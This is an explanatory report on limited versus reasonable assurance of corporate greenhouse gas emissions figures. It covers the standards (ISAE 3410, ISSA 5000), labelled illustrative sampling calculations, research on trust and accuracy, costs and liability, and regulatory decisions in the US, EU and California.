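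The most informative part may be the list of what the verifier did not do. In the model report that HKICPA prints, the verifier says it asked about the control environment but did not evaluate the design of particular controls or test whether they worked. It also checked whether the estimation methods were appropriate, but did not test the data behind the estimates. The list is optional, and according to A142 a complete one may be impossible, because a verifier that has studied the risks less closely may not know everything it would have done at the higher level.

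### Why limited assurance covers a range

Limited assurance under ISAE 3410 covers a range of work in practice, although no paragraph of the standard describes it that way. The definitions set only loose limits, and the verifier judges how much work to do within them. Some procedures that are required only for reasonable assurance may still be appropriate for limited assurance (paragraph 8). For example, if a company records its data only electronically, the verifier may decide that it has to test the controls (A4). The verifier may also test an estimate in depth or make its own estimate (A104).

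Two firms could examine the cement works under the same standard and do very different amounts of work. One might interview the plant manager, compare this year's totals with last year's and spend a morning on site. The other might also read the calibration certificates, check 25 delivery notes and recalculate the emissions from limestone. Both could then sign the same negatively worded conclusion, and readers could see the difference only in each firm's summary of its work.

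A law that requires "limited assurance" without further detail therefore leaves the amount of checking to the verifier's judgment, probably under some pressure from the fee. Lawmakers can narrow the range by prescribing procedures, such as a site visit every year or an examination of every calibration certificate. National law or an emissions trading scheme may prescribe procedures, as A7 notes.

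### What changes under ISSA 5000

ISSA 5000 replaces ISAE 3410 for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and for information as at a specific date on or after that day. The IAASB approved the withdrawal of ISAE 3410 in March 2025.

One change is that ISSA 5000 covers greenhouse gas information however the company presents it. ISAE 3410 does not apply where the emissions statement is a relatively minor part of what the verifier is checking, so the verifier would use ISAE 3000, the general standard, for a carbon figure in a long sustainability report. ISSA 5000 applies whether the works publishes its 412,000 tonnes in a separate statement or in a larger report.

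The verifier will also need fewer documents under ISSA 5000. Someone who uses ISAE 3410 must comply with ISAE 3000 as well. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the new standard as standalone, except for the standards on quality management and the code of ethics. ISSA 5000 still presents the requirements for limited and reasonable assurance side by side.

At least one requirement for testing data differs between ISAE 3410 and ISSA 5000. Paragraph 40R of ISAE 3410 requires a reasonable assurance verifier to carry out tests of details or analytical procedures for every material type of emission, however low the risk. According to a paper from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) on the final changes to ISSA 5000, that standard has a similar requirement for material disclosures, but the verifier has only to "consider the need" for such work. The paper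 adds that the IAASB limited even this duty to reasonable assurance. A limited assurance verifier therefore still has no fixed minimum of testing for each material figure, and the minimum for reasonable assurance looks somewhat weaker than before.

The text of ISSA 5000 should not change again soon. The IAASB left it out of a set of narrow amendments to its other standards, partly because it thought a new standard in an evolving field benefits from a stable text (*Basis for Conclusions*, 2026).

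The changeover will differ between countries. Where a country has adopted ISAE 3000 but not yet ISSA 5000, the IAASB accepts that verifiers can keep using the older standard, but they cannot then claim international compliance. Australia has adopted a version of ISSA 5000, but it does not apply where the local version of ISAE 3410 is compulsory, according to the *ASSA 5000 Basis for Conclusions* from the country's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB). These changes do not affect ISO 14064-3, which a different organisation publishes.

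### An illustrative calculation

ISAE 3410 allows a smaller sample for limited assurance (paragraph A105) but does not specify how much smaller. Neither ISAE 3410 nor ISO 14064-3 sets a percentage for verification risk, so the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a haulage company's emissions all come from diesel, which it records on several thousand fuel receipts. As in the earlier coal example, let verification risk equal inherent risk × control risk × detection risk, with inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. The chance that a material misstatement arises and gets past the company's controls is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This would be the verification risk if the verifier did no testing.

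For reasonable assurance, a target verification risk of 5% again allows a detection risk of 12.5%. If the verifier accepts a verification risk of 30% for limited assurance, detection risk can be as high as 0.30 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. The verifier could then miss three out of four material misstatements that reached it and still meet its target.

To turn these figures into sample sizes, suppose a material misstatement would leave 5% of the receipts wrong, and the verifier recognises every wrong receipt it checks. If it picks *n* receipts at random, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^*n*. The verifier needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to the permitted detection risk.

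| Target verification risk | Permitted detection risk | Receipts to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12.5% | 41 |
| 10% | 25% | 28 |
| 20% | 50% | 14 |
| 30% | 75% | 6 |

A verifier could plausibly describe any of the last three rows as limited assurance, since the standards do not define the boundary. In the last row, checking six receipts reduces the risk only from 40% to about 30%. The verifier can truthfully say that it noticed nothing wrong, but it has learned little about the figure.

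The same calculation depends heavily on the company's controls. If the verifier assumes that they are good and sets control risk at 0.1, it could reach a verification risk of 5% with a detection risk of 62.5%, which requires testing only ten receipts. The ISO guidance covers this situation, in which strong controls make up for light testing. But if the true control risk is 0.5, the verification risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.625, or 25%. The verifier would still believe that it was 5%, and limited assurance does not require the tests of controls that could reveal the error.

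### An error that the lower level would probably miss

At the cement works, a scale under the conveyor belt weighs the limestone on its way to the kiln. Suppose it has read 8% low since a repair three years ago. The works reports 260,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from limestone, but the true figure is about 282,600. The difference of 22,600 tonnes exceeds the materiality level of 20,600 tonnes.

For limited assurance, a verifier may simply ask how often the company calibrates its measuring equipment, while for reasonable assurance it may examine the calibration records or test the equipment independently. HKICPA draws nearly this contrast in A90. The works manager can truthfully tell a limited assurance verifier that a technician comes every January to calibrate the scale. But the technician recorded an 8% error on the certificate, and someone in the office filed it without adjusting the scale.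 Either of the reasonable assurance procedures would reveal the error.

A larger sample would not reveal the error. Every entry in the daily log records the scale's reading, so the log agrees with the report whether the verifier checks 6 entries or 41. To find the error, the verifier needs evidence that does not come from the scale.

A limited assurance verifier could still catch the scale error. Chemistry largely determines how much limestone is needed for a tonne of cement clinker, the material that leaves the kiln, and a footnote to A90 recognises that a verifier may use such fixed relationships to make a precise prediction even in limited assurance. An 8% gap ought to stand out, and the verifier would then have to pursue it under 49L. But 42L does not require a prediction that precise, and a verifier who only compared this year's limestone with last year's would find nothing unusual,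 because the scale was wrong in both years.

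## Whether the higher level changes accuracy or readers' trust

The example of the cement works' faulty scale gives a reason to expect more accurate figures from reasonable assurance, but it is based on the rules and doesn't show what happens in practice. Researchers have studied whether assurance makes readers trust a figure more and whether it makes the figure more accurate. Most of the evidence on trust comes from experiments, several of which compare the two levels directly. There is less evidence on accuracy, and most of it compares companies with some assurance to companies with none.

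### Experiments with readers

In these experiments, all participants read the same company information, but different groups read different assurance reports. If one group trusts the company's figure more, the likely cause is the difference between the reports.

*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, with 110 auditors who averaged 8.7 years' experience. Participants read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its water-saving target, then read either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. They rated, on 11-point scales, how likely the water disclosure was to be fairly stated, accurate and complete, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

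| Participants | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |

The investors rated limited assurance below reasonable assurance, but by only about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups rated reasonable assurance almost the same. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that investors may place too much confidence in limited assurance.

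That conclusion is tentative. The statistical test of whether the two groups respond differently to the level gives a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the researchers had predicted the direction of the result and used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in that direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The auditors' ratings are also only a benchmark. The standards attach no probability to limited assurance, so nobody can say that 5.80 is the right amount of confidence.

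The experiment may also overstate how well ordinary readers tell the levels apart. Unlike investors skimming a sustainability report, participants had to answer questions about the assurance report, and anyone who got them wrong received feedback and tried again.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Bhaskar and colleagues cite two studies as finding that readers had more confidence at the higher level of assurance: Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett's 2003 study of report formats for "moderate" assurance, and Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart's *Assurance of sustainability reports* (2009). In the 2009 study, however, having assurance made environmental and social information seem more reliable to participants, but the level made no significant difference on average. The effect of the level depended on whether an accountant or a specialist consultant had signed the report.

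Sheldon and Jenkins, in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance on the believability* (2020), asked 153 non-expert readers how believable they found a company's environmental report. The report described either good or bad performance and came with limited, reasonable or no assurance. Without assurance, readers found bad news more believable than good news, presumably because a company has little reason to invent bad news. Limited assurance removed this difference, as did reasonable assurance.

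Professional readers may be harder to satisfy. Rivière-Giordano, Giordano-Spring and Cho (2018) tested 108 financial analysts in *Does the level of assurance statement on environmental disclosure affect investor assessment?* and found them less likely to recommend a company whose environmental disclosure had low-level assurance than one with no assurance statement. *Assurance on CSR reports*, an experiment with bank directors, found that assurance on a corporate social responsibility report had a stronger effect when it was at the reasonable level and when an accounting firm gave it, although the groups were small.

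The analysts may have been reacting to the company's choice of assurance level. The experiment assumed that companies choose their own level, and a company that picked the lower one when it could have bought the higher may look as if it has something to hide. That would explain why the analysts didn't treat a little checking as better than none, as they should have if assurance were only a source of evidence. Bhaskar and colleagues found a weak sign of the same reaction. Investors thought managers slightly less credible when they had chosen limited assurance, whereas auditors did not. If this is the explanation, the penalty should disappear where the law fixes the level, because the level would no longer reflect the company's choice.

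### Whether readers respond to the wording or the label

A limited assurance report differs from a reasonable assurance report in its stated level, the negative form of its conclusion, and its warning that the verifier did less work. Readers might react to any of these differences.

In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) tested the effect of the warning separately. Participants read limited or reasonable assurance reports, with or without statements comparing the amount of evidence and the level of assurance with those of the other kind of engagement. The study found that readers could not distinguish the levels without these statements, so the negative form of the conclusion was apparently not enough by itself.

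Some readers might even mistake limited assurance for the higher level. A limited assurance report usually describes the verifier's work at greater length, and a reader who doesn't know why could take the longer description as a sign of a more thorough check.

The limited assurance report in the 2025 experiment contained a contrasting statement, which explained that a review (the American term for a limited engagement) is substantially less in scope than an examination (a reasonable one). The investors' better performance is consistent with Low and Boo's result. But the label and the form of the conclusion changed along with the statement, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The evidence for the contrasting statement is better than the evidence for the label or the form of the conclusion.

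ISAE 3410 now requires such a comparison in limited assurance reports, so most readers of new reports should at least be able to see it. They may still have to work out which figures it applies to, because accountants also issue hybrid reports, which give reasonable assurance on some disclosures and limited assurance on others (Sheldon, 2016, *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*).

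### Assurance and the quality of reported emissions

Measuring accuracy is harder because researchers rarely know a company's true emissions. Brandon Gipper, Fiona Sequeira and Shawn Shi therefore built a model that predicts a company's emissions from its industry and production, and treated a reported figure as better the closer it came to the prediction. Their data came from 4,000 sustainability reports that 750 S&P 500 companies published between 2010 and 2020. *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention* (Gelfand, 2024) reports that assurance improved the quality of scope 1 figures (emissions from a company's own sources) by 26% and of scope 2 figures (emissions from producing the energy it buys) by 34%.

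These percentages do not mean that assurance removed a quarter or a third of the errors. A cement works with an unusually efficient kiln could report its emissions correctly and still be far from the prediction. Such cases may largely cancel out across hundreds of companies, but the measure is still indirect. A verifier who questioned only figures that looked unusual for the industry would also score well on it, even if some of those figures were right.

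Gelfand gives two reasons to think the verifiers' work caused at least part of the improvement. Companies used the process to fix problems in their carbon accounting and correct figures from earlier years. Also, in data from 42 other countries, quality improved more where assurance was mandatory, as in Italy, France and Spain. Where it was mandatory, companies could not choose whether to have their figures checked, so the result is less likely to reflect the kind of company that volunteers.

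The effect was also stronger when assurance was more thorough, which is the closest these results come to supporting the higher level. But the 26% and 34% figures compare some assurance with none, so a regulator can't use them to estimate what it would gain by replacing limited assurance with reasonable assurance.

*On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) compares emissions reported by companies with and without assurance, using 19,950 annual figures that listed companies around the world reported between 2016 and 2021. After controlling for industry, country, year, revenue, number of employees and other factors, companies with assurance reported 13.7% higher scope 1 emissions and 9.5% higher carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) than those without it.

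This pattern would appear if companies without assurance left out sources or chose emissions factors that lowered their reported totals. It would also appear if dirtier companies faced more public pressure and bought assurance in response. Berg and colleagues recorded only whether a company had assurance, so their result does not distinguish limited from reasonable assurance either.

Rohani, Jabbour and Aliyu (2023), in *Corporate incentives for obtaining higher level of carbon assurance*, compared reasonable with limited assurance using 559 annual observations of 170 American companies from 2012 to 2017. About a quarter of the observations had reasonable assurance. Companies with reasonable assurance showed a marginally better change in emissions per dollar of sales in the following year.

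That outcome is the company's reported environmental performance, which more accurate reporting could make look worse. Suppose a verifier discovers that the cement works has been understating its limestone emissions by 22,600 tonnes. Once the works corrects the error, its reported emissions rise even though its actual emissions haven't changed. In the data of Rohani and colleagues, that correction could look like a decline in performance.

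Restatements, in which a company revises published figures, have a similar problem. The works would probably discover the scale error under reasonable assurance and restate three years of emissions, but under limited assurance it might never find the error and so restate nothing. A researcher who counted restatements as errors would conclude that reasonable assurance made the figures worse.

Companies may also restate selectively. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, found that the same company was more likely to restate its past emissions in years when it merged with another business, and less likely in years when it sold one. After a merger, adding the new business's past emissions to the old totals makes the increase in emissions look smaller. After a sale, leaving the old totals alone makes the company appear to have cut its emissions.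 A restatement may therefore reflect careful checking, bad records or a wish to make the trend look better.

### The selection problem

Companies that choose reasonable assurance probably already differ from those that choose limited assurance. A company with calibrated meters and orderly records can buy the higher level more cheaply and with less risk of embarrassment. If its figures turn out to be more accurate, the reason may be its meters and records rather than the verifier's work.

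An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that half of 200 companies have good records and half have poor ones. Material errors occur in 5% of the reports based on good records and 25% of those based on poor ones. In the good-records group, 80 companies choose reasonable assurance, as do 20 in the poor-records group, and the rest choose limited assurance. The verifiers never find an error.

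| | Companies with good records | Companies with poor records | Reports with material errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable assurance | 80 | 20 | 4 + 5 = 9 out of 100 |
| Limited assurance | 20 | 80 | 1 + 20 = 21 out of 100 |

The companies with reasonable assurance have fewer than half as many errors, even though the verifiers did nothing to reduce them. A researcher could control for company size and industry and still be misled, because databases rarely include the quality of a company's records.

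In the American sample that Rohani and colleagues studied, the use of reasonable assurance varied widely by industry. Electric utilities accounted for 28 of the observations with reasonable assurance, more than any other industry, while telecommunications, textiles, healthcare providers and professional services had none. Utilities have commercial reasons to measure their fuel closely, regardless of who checks their emissions reports.

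Selection can also work the other way, with companies buying assurance because their figures are in doubt. Gipper, Sampson and Shi studied 896 public companies and 480 high-profile climate controversies between 2012 and 2021. In the four years after a controversy, companies reported lower direct emissions than their production would predict. The gap was concentrated among companies that had not made costly changes such as investing in cleaner technology, which suggests they had changed their accounting rather than their emissions. These companies also became more likely to obtain assurance, but Gipper and colleagues found that assurance did not reduce the under-reporting unless the board also oversaw the company's climate reporting.

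This is one of the more worrying findings for a regulator, because a company under pressure may buy assurance for credibility while using whatever discretion the criteria allow to lower the number it reports. Since most corporate carbon assurance is limited, the result may apply more to limited assurance than to reasonable assurance, but the study does not show that reasonable assurance would have stopped the practice.

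### A study that could separate the two effects

The EU carbon market cannot provide the missing comparison, because verifiers there must aim for reasonable assurance on every emissions report they check. A regulator could make the cleanest comparison by assigning the levels at random. It could take several hundred companies that report under the same criteria and, before the year begins, tell half to expect limited assurance and half to expect reasonable assurance. Random assignment would spread good and bad record-keepers about evenly between the groups. Afterwards, a separate team that did not know which level each company had been assigned would remeasure each company's emissions, using evidence from outside the company where possible.

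Researchers should keep each company's draft figure as well as its final one. If the drafts in the reasonable assurance group are more accurate, the prospect of a deeper check has made companies more careful. Any further improvement in the final figures comes from correcting errors that the verifier found.

If 10% of reports still contained a material error after limited assurance and 5% did after reasonable assurance, the study would need about 430 companies in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Remeasuring 860 companies would be expensive.

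A smaller study could give each company both levels of assurance, so that the company's choice of level would not affect the result. One team would carry out a limited engagement on the cement works' draft report and record its conclusion. A second team would then carry out a reasonable engagement on the same draft without seeing the first team's work. If only the second team found the faulty scale, researchers could count that as an error that limited assurance had missed. This design would measure the gap in detection, which matters most here, but it would overlook any error that both teams missed and would not show whether the higher level makes companies more careful.

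### What a regulator can conclude

Confidence and accuracy can change independently. In the experiment with the electronics manufacturer, the water figure stayed the same, but investors' confidence in it differed by almost a point between the two assurance reports. If the cement works corrects its limestone figure before publication, the report becomes more accurate, but readers may never know about the correction.

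Investors have some reason to care about both accuracy and readers' trust, since other investors' confidence affects a company's share price. A regulator should care mainly about accuracy, because it uses the figure to decide what a company owes or which rules apply to it. But its staff are readers too, and their confidence affects which companies they inspect. If they respond to limited assurance like the MBA students rather than the experienced auditors, they may not check some figures as closely as they should. Training would help, as would a contrasting statement near the conclusion.

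Research on accuracy supports requiring an independent check and gives some reason to prefer a thorough one. It does not establish how many more errors reasonable assurance would prevent than limited assurance. For now, the case for reasonable assurance rests mostly on its more extensive procedures.

A regulator could improve on this without running an experiment. In the EU carbon market, the verification report is required to describe only uncorrected misstatements. If verifiers also had to report the size and cause of each corrected error, the regulator would learn how much verification changes the figures. A scheme that used both levels could then compare the errors found under each, though it would have to account for why companies were at one level or the other.

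## What each level costs and why lawmakers have kept or dropped the higher one

A regulator can't yet measure what it would gain from reasonable assurance, but it can estimate how much more that level costs than limited assurance. Several lawmakers have reached different decisions on whether to require reasonable assurance for emissions reports.

### The verifier's fee

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (2022) proposed making public companies report their emissions and have the scope 1 and 2 figures assured. It estimates the cost of limited and reasonable assurance separately for two classes of company. Large accelerated filers have at least $700 million worth of shares held by outside investors, and accelerated filers have, broadly, between $75 million and $700 million.

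| Estimate of the yearly fee | Company | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable ÷ limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC, 2022 | Accelerated filer | $45,000 (range $30,000–60,000) | $75,000 (range $50,000–100,000) | 1.67 |
| SEC, 2022 | Large accelerated filer | $110,000 (range $75,000–145,000) | $175,000 (range $115,000–235,000) | 1.59 |
| SEC, 2024 estimate in 2026 prices | Either class | $56,916 | | |

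The ratio of about 1.6 is closer to an assumption than a finding. The SEC started from the median 2020 fee for auditing a large accelerated filer's financial statements, $2,781,962. It took 5%, 7.5% and 10% of that fee because a 2015 study by Casey and Grenier suggested that assurance on a sustainability report costs between 5% and 10% as much as the audit. The middle figure is about $208,600. The SEC then adjusted it because emissions are only part of a sustainability report, and also for the premium a verifier might charge when its report goes into an official filing and for the average price difference between the two levels. That last adjustment accounts for the gap between $110,000 and $175,000, so the ratio reflects what the SEC already believed about prices and isn't independent evidence.

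The last row of the table comes from the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), which updates the estimates for the final 2024 rule for inflation. If the 2,348 large accelerated filers and 541 accelerated filers that the 2024 rule could have reached had all paid the middle 2022 fees for limited assurance, the average would have been about $98,000. The SEC's new estimate is about $41,000 lower, even after the adjustment for inflation. The gap between the two levels for a large company was originally only $65,000, so the uncertainty about either fee is not much smaller than the difference between them.

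Much of a verifier's work hardly depends on the level of assurance, which may explain why the ratio is only 1.6 when the amount of testing differs by more. The haulage company's verifier had to check 41 receipts for reasonable assurance and as few as 6 for limited. At either level, a verifier also has to agree a contract, learn how the company produces its figure, write a report and have a colleague review the file. Suppose these other tasks take ten days at either level, and the testing takes five days for limited assurance and fifteen for reasonable. The total then rises from 15 days to 25, a ratio of 1.67.

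Moving from limited to reasonable assurance adds a modest cost for a listed company. For a large accelerated filer, the extra $65,000 is about 2.3% of the median financial audit fee, and for an accelerated filer, the extra $30,000 is about 3%. Many companies would also start from limited assurance. One report that the SEC cites found that 51% of the thousand largest American listed companies used outside assurance on their sustainability reporting in 2024. A company that already has limited assurance would pay only the difference, while a large company with no assurance would pay the whole $175,000.

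Emissions assurance would presumably cost smaller companies more relative to their revenue, as financial audits do. In 2020, audit fees came to 0.16% of revenue for the median company in the two larger classes but 1.1% for the companies below them, because part of any audit costs the same however small the client is. The SEC warned that its cost estimates might be too low, since checking emissions could differ from checking accounts, or might become too high as more firms learn to do the work.

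All these figures are for American listed companies, many of which have dozens of sites. A verifier examining one cement works in the EU carbon market might charge far less.

### The company's own costs

A company also has to produce the figure, which can cost as much as having it checked. Several firms that sell emissions accounting told the SEC what they charged, and none of their prices included a verifier's fee.

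| Service | First year | Later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software platform, scopes 1 and 2, client with no data or policies | $45,000 | Expected to fall |
| Same platform, client with data and policies in place | $25,000 | Expected to fall |
| Consultant, scopes 1, 2 and 3, client with no experience | $75,000–125,000 | About $40,000 if only scopes 1 and 2 need recalculating |
| Data management firm | $10,000 to set up | $12,000 plus $1,200 per building |

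A company with 20 buildings would pay the last of these firms $36,000 a year once its system was running. In the other quotations, the first year costs more because somebody has to find the data and decide how to organise them. The SEC likewise estimated that its 2022 proposal as a whole, which covered much more than emissions, would cost a larger company $640,000 in the first year and $530,000 in each later year.

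The internal work can cost far more than the assurance. One large American manufacturer reported spending between $200,000 and $350,000 a year on its own staff and another $400,000 on auditors and consultants to produce its voluntary climate disclosures. The auditors reviewed data quality and collection procedures, but the company obtained no third-party assurance. The spending covered several reporting frameworks, so a carbon figure alone would cost less. The company said the total was less than 0.1% of its revenue.

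These prices are for measuring emissions, but a regulator choosing between the levels needs to know what a company that could already pass a limited engagement must spend to pass a reasonable one. At the cement works, the colleague who compares the coal figures with invoices would have to record each comparison. Somebody would have to read the conveyor scale's calibration certificate and act on it. The company might also need a second person to approve changes to the spreadsheet, and perhaps a new meter.

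The cost of moving from limited to reasonable assurance could depend heavily on the state of a company's records. In an invented example, two large companies make the move and each pays its verifier an extra $65,000 a year for five years, or $325,000 in all. The first has orderly records and pays nothing more. The second also spends $150,000 on meters and controls in the first year and $40,000 in each of the next four, which brings its total to $635,000, nearly twice what the first company pays to receive the same opinion.

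It is debatable whether that $310,000 is a cost of assurance. The criteria are the same at both levels, and a company that had followed them properly would already own a working scale. On this view, the money is the cost of reporting correctly, which the company had avoided because limited assurance was unlikely to expose the problem. A company that has to pay the $310,000 will probably disagree, and a lawmaker who counts only the verifier's fee will underestimate the opposition. But a lawmaker who counts the full amount as a cost of reasonable assurance should also count the resulting improvement in the figures as a benefit.

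### Liability as a further cost

In the United States, the level of assurance can also change who pays when a figure is wrong. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells securities to the public. They must show that the document contained a material untruth or omission, but not that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, its directors, and any expert who agreed to be named as having certified part of the document. The expert's main defence is to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the part it certified was true.

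Under the 2024 version of the SEC's rule, a verifier who gave limited assurance on emissions would not count as an expert under section 11, just as an auditor who only reviews a company's quarterly accounts does not. A verifier who gave reasonable assurance would have no such exemption. Section 11 could apply to the emissions figures in an annual report because companies often incorporate their annual reports into registration statements by reference.

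Suppose an American cement company sold shares using documents that repeated the faulty limestone figure. After a reasonable assurance engagement, investors who lost money because of the error could sue the verifier, which would have to defend the quality of its work and would find it hard to explain why nobody had read the calibration certificate. After a limited engagement, the investors would have to rely on other laws, such as those against securities fraud, and would generally have to show that the verifier knew the figure was wrong or was reckless about it.

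A careful verifier would charge for that exposure. If it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $20 million, it would want about $20,000 more for the engagement, or 11% on top of a $175,000 fee. Those numbers are invented, and an insurer might ask for more while claims of this kind are unfamiliar. The 2022 fee estimates include an allowance for the extra amount charged for reports in official filings, but the SEC did not say how much of it was for liability.

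Liability can also affect whether companies seek assurance. Under the 2024 rule, a company that reported emissions in an SEC filing and voluntarily had them checked had to disclose certain facts about the engagement. The SEC said in its 2026 analysis that this exposes the company to lawsuits over the disclosure and might deter some companies from buying assurance, especially if they doubt the quality of the work. Commenters on the original proposal also expected auditors to raise their fees and insurers to raise their premiums.

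The argument for liability is that it makes verifiers pay for some of their own mistakes. A verifier has reason to please the company that pays it, and the risk of being sued by investors gives it a reason to be careful. Exempting limited assurance largely removes that risk at the level where the verifier has the most freedom to decide how much work to do. But the exemption is arguably fair, because a verifier hired to make inquiries and compare totals should not have to answer for failing to do an audit.

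### How the United States lost its planned step

The SEC's March 2022 proposal would have phased in both levels of assurance quickly. According to the Sierra Club's *Preliminary Analysis of Climate Risk Disclosure Rule* (2024), large accelerated filers would have needed limited assurance for their 2024 financial year and reasonable assurance for 2026. Accelerated filers would have followed a year later at each step.

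The SEC's proposed climate disclosure rule drew more than 24,000 comment letters, according to Davis Polk's *Amid storm of controversy, SEC adopts final climate disclosure rules*, and the final rule was narrower. Under the schedule in JD Supra's *Climates Change SEC’s Disclosure Rules*, large accelerated filers would need limited assurance by 2029 and reasonable assurance by 2033. Other accelerated filers would need only limited assurance, by 2031. Smaller and newer companies are exempt from reporting emissions.

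In its final rule, the SEC also limited the reporting duty itself by requiring a company to disclose its scope 1 or scope 2 emissions only if they are material, as Deloitte's *Comprehensive Analysis of the SEC’s Landmark Climate Disclosure Rule* (2024) explains. A large company that decided investors didn't need the figure would therefore have nothing to assure. The SEC (2024) announced the rule as a response to investors' demand for reliable information that also took account of the cost.

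The SEC approved the compromise rule on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two, and opponents and supporters of stricter rules both went to court. On 4 April the SEC suspended the rule until the courts decided the case. After a change of administration, it voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule. In September 2025 the federal appeals court hearing the case put it on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal public process or resumed defending it.

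On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to withdraw the whole rule, and it accepted comments until 3 August. Chemnick (2026), in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, reported that some pension managers objected, saying mandatory disclosure gave them information they could not always get elsewhere. The SEC appears not to have issued a final withdrawal. As of early December 2026 the rule formally remains in place, but it has never taken effect and no company has to follow it.

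The SEC gives several reasons for withdrawing the rule. It now believes that Congress never gave it the power to adopt such a rule, that existing law requires companies to disclose material climate risks, and that climate policy lies outside the purpose of securities law. It also argues that the rule costs more than the information is worth and discourages companies from going public. None of these reasons depends on the difference between limited and reasonable assurance.

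The SEC expects withdrawing its climate disclosure rule to save companies about $4.9 billion a year over ten years (Dewey, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*). If all 2,348 large accelerated filers had to move from limited to reasonable assurance at the middle fees of 2022, verifiers would charge them about $153 million more a year, roughly 3% of those savings. The figure would be lower in practice, since companies with immaterial emissions would be exempt and no company would have to move before 2033. Limited assurance was the cheapest yearly requirement the SEC priced. The most expensive, at $395,138, was showing the financial effects of severe weather and other climate matters in the accounts.

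The SEC did count one problem with the assurance requirement against the rule. Commenters had said there were too few qualified verifiers, so a sudden rise in demand would push up fees, at least for a while. This is a reasonable argument for phasing in a requirement, and the 2024 rule gave the market five years to prepare for the lower level and nine for the higher. It is less convincing as a reason to have no requirement, because firms have little reason to train verifiers if nobody has to hire them.

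Dewey criticises the proposal for putting a dollar value on the savings to companies but not on the losses to investors. That criticism is fair, but supporters of reasonable assurance cannot quantify the errors it would prevent either.

### The EU's corporate reports and California's

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required large companies to report on their environmental and social effects, including their emissions, and to obtain limited assurance on those reports. The law also planned a move to reasonable assurance if the European Commission found it feasible for auditors and companies, in which case the Commission was to adopt standards for it by October 2028.

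In February 2025 the Commission proposed to delete the step up to reasonable assurance as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation. Companies would then know that their assurance bills would not rise for this reason. The EU adopted the revised directive in February 2026. It keeps the requirement for limited assurance but, as the SEC notes, covers fewer companies and gives them more time.

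Unlike the American withdrawal, the Commission's decision was about the level of assurance itself. The Commission kept the duties to report and to have the report checked, and removed only the prospect of requiring reasonable assurance. This makes sense if the main aim is to reduce costs quickly, because the reports cover many topics, and reasonable assurance on all of them would take far more work than on carbon dioxide emissions alone. The Commission could instead have required reasonable assurance only for emissions, where the criteria are well developed and carbon market verifiers already have long experience. A company that expected reasonable assurance to become compulsory in a few years might have begun to repair its controls, and it now has less reason to.

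California has so far kept its planned increase. Its Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) applies to American companies that do business in the state and have yearly revenue above $1 billion. They must report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027. The act calls for limited assurance of scope 1 and 2 figures from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. Scope 3 figures, which depend on data from other companies, are due to need only limited assurance in 2030.

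In November 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block California's SB 253 while litigation continued, although it did block a companion law on climate-related financial risk. According to Dewey, California's disclosure requirements cover about 5,000 large companies. Many of these are listed companies that the SEC's rule would also have covered, so California may end up requiring much of what the SEC is trying to withdraw. The SEC's withdrawal would therefore save those companies little on assurance.

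California, the SEC and the EU all put limited assurance first and planned reasonable assurance for later, while the ISO guidance recommends the opposite order. Lawmakers had practical reasons for their order, which gives companies several years to improve their records before they risk an unfavourable opinion and gives verifiers time to hire. But it also means that limited assurance applies in the years when the records are likely to be worst, and postponing reasonable assurance gives its opponents time to remove it.

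### The carbon border charge

The EU required the higher level from the start in its newest carbon price, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). CBAM is a charge on imported cement, steel, fertiliser and some other goods, based on the emissions released in making them. It is meant to stop foreign producers from undercutting European ones that pay for their emissions. The charge covers goods imported from 2026, and an accredited verifier has to check a factory's actual emissions if an importer relies on them.

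The required level is reasonable assurance, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) defines in nearly the same words as the rules for the EU carbon market. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. According to its recitals, the verifier should aim for an opinion that gives reasonable assurance on the factory's total emissions.

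Materiality works a little differently here than in the carbon market. The verifier applies a 5% materiality level to the emissions per tonne of each kind of good, as well as to the factory's total. Suppose a foreign factory makes two products, each responsible for 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and sells only the first in the EU. If it attributed 6,000 tonnes from the first product to the second, its total of 160,000 tonnes would still be right, so a test of the total would miss the error. But the figure for the exported product would be 7.5% too low, and the importer would pay too little.

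A second 5% materiality level applies to the figure for free allowances. European producers still receive some allowances free, and the border charge accounts for this so that imports aren't treated worse. An error in this figure also changes the bill, which is presumably why the Commission set a separate level for it.

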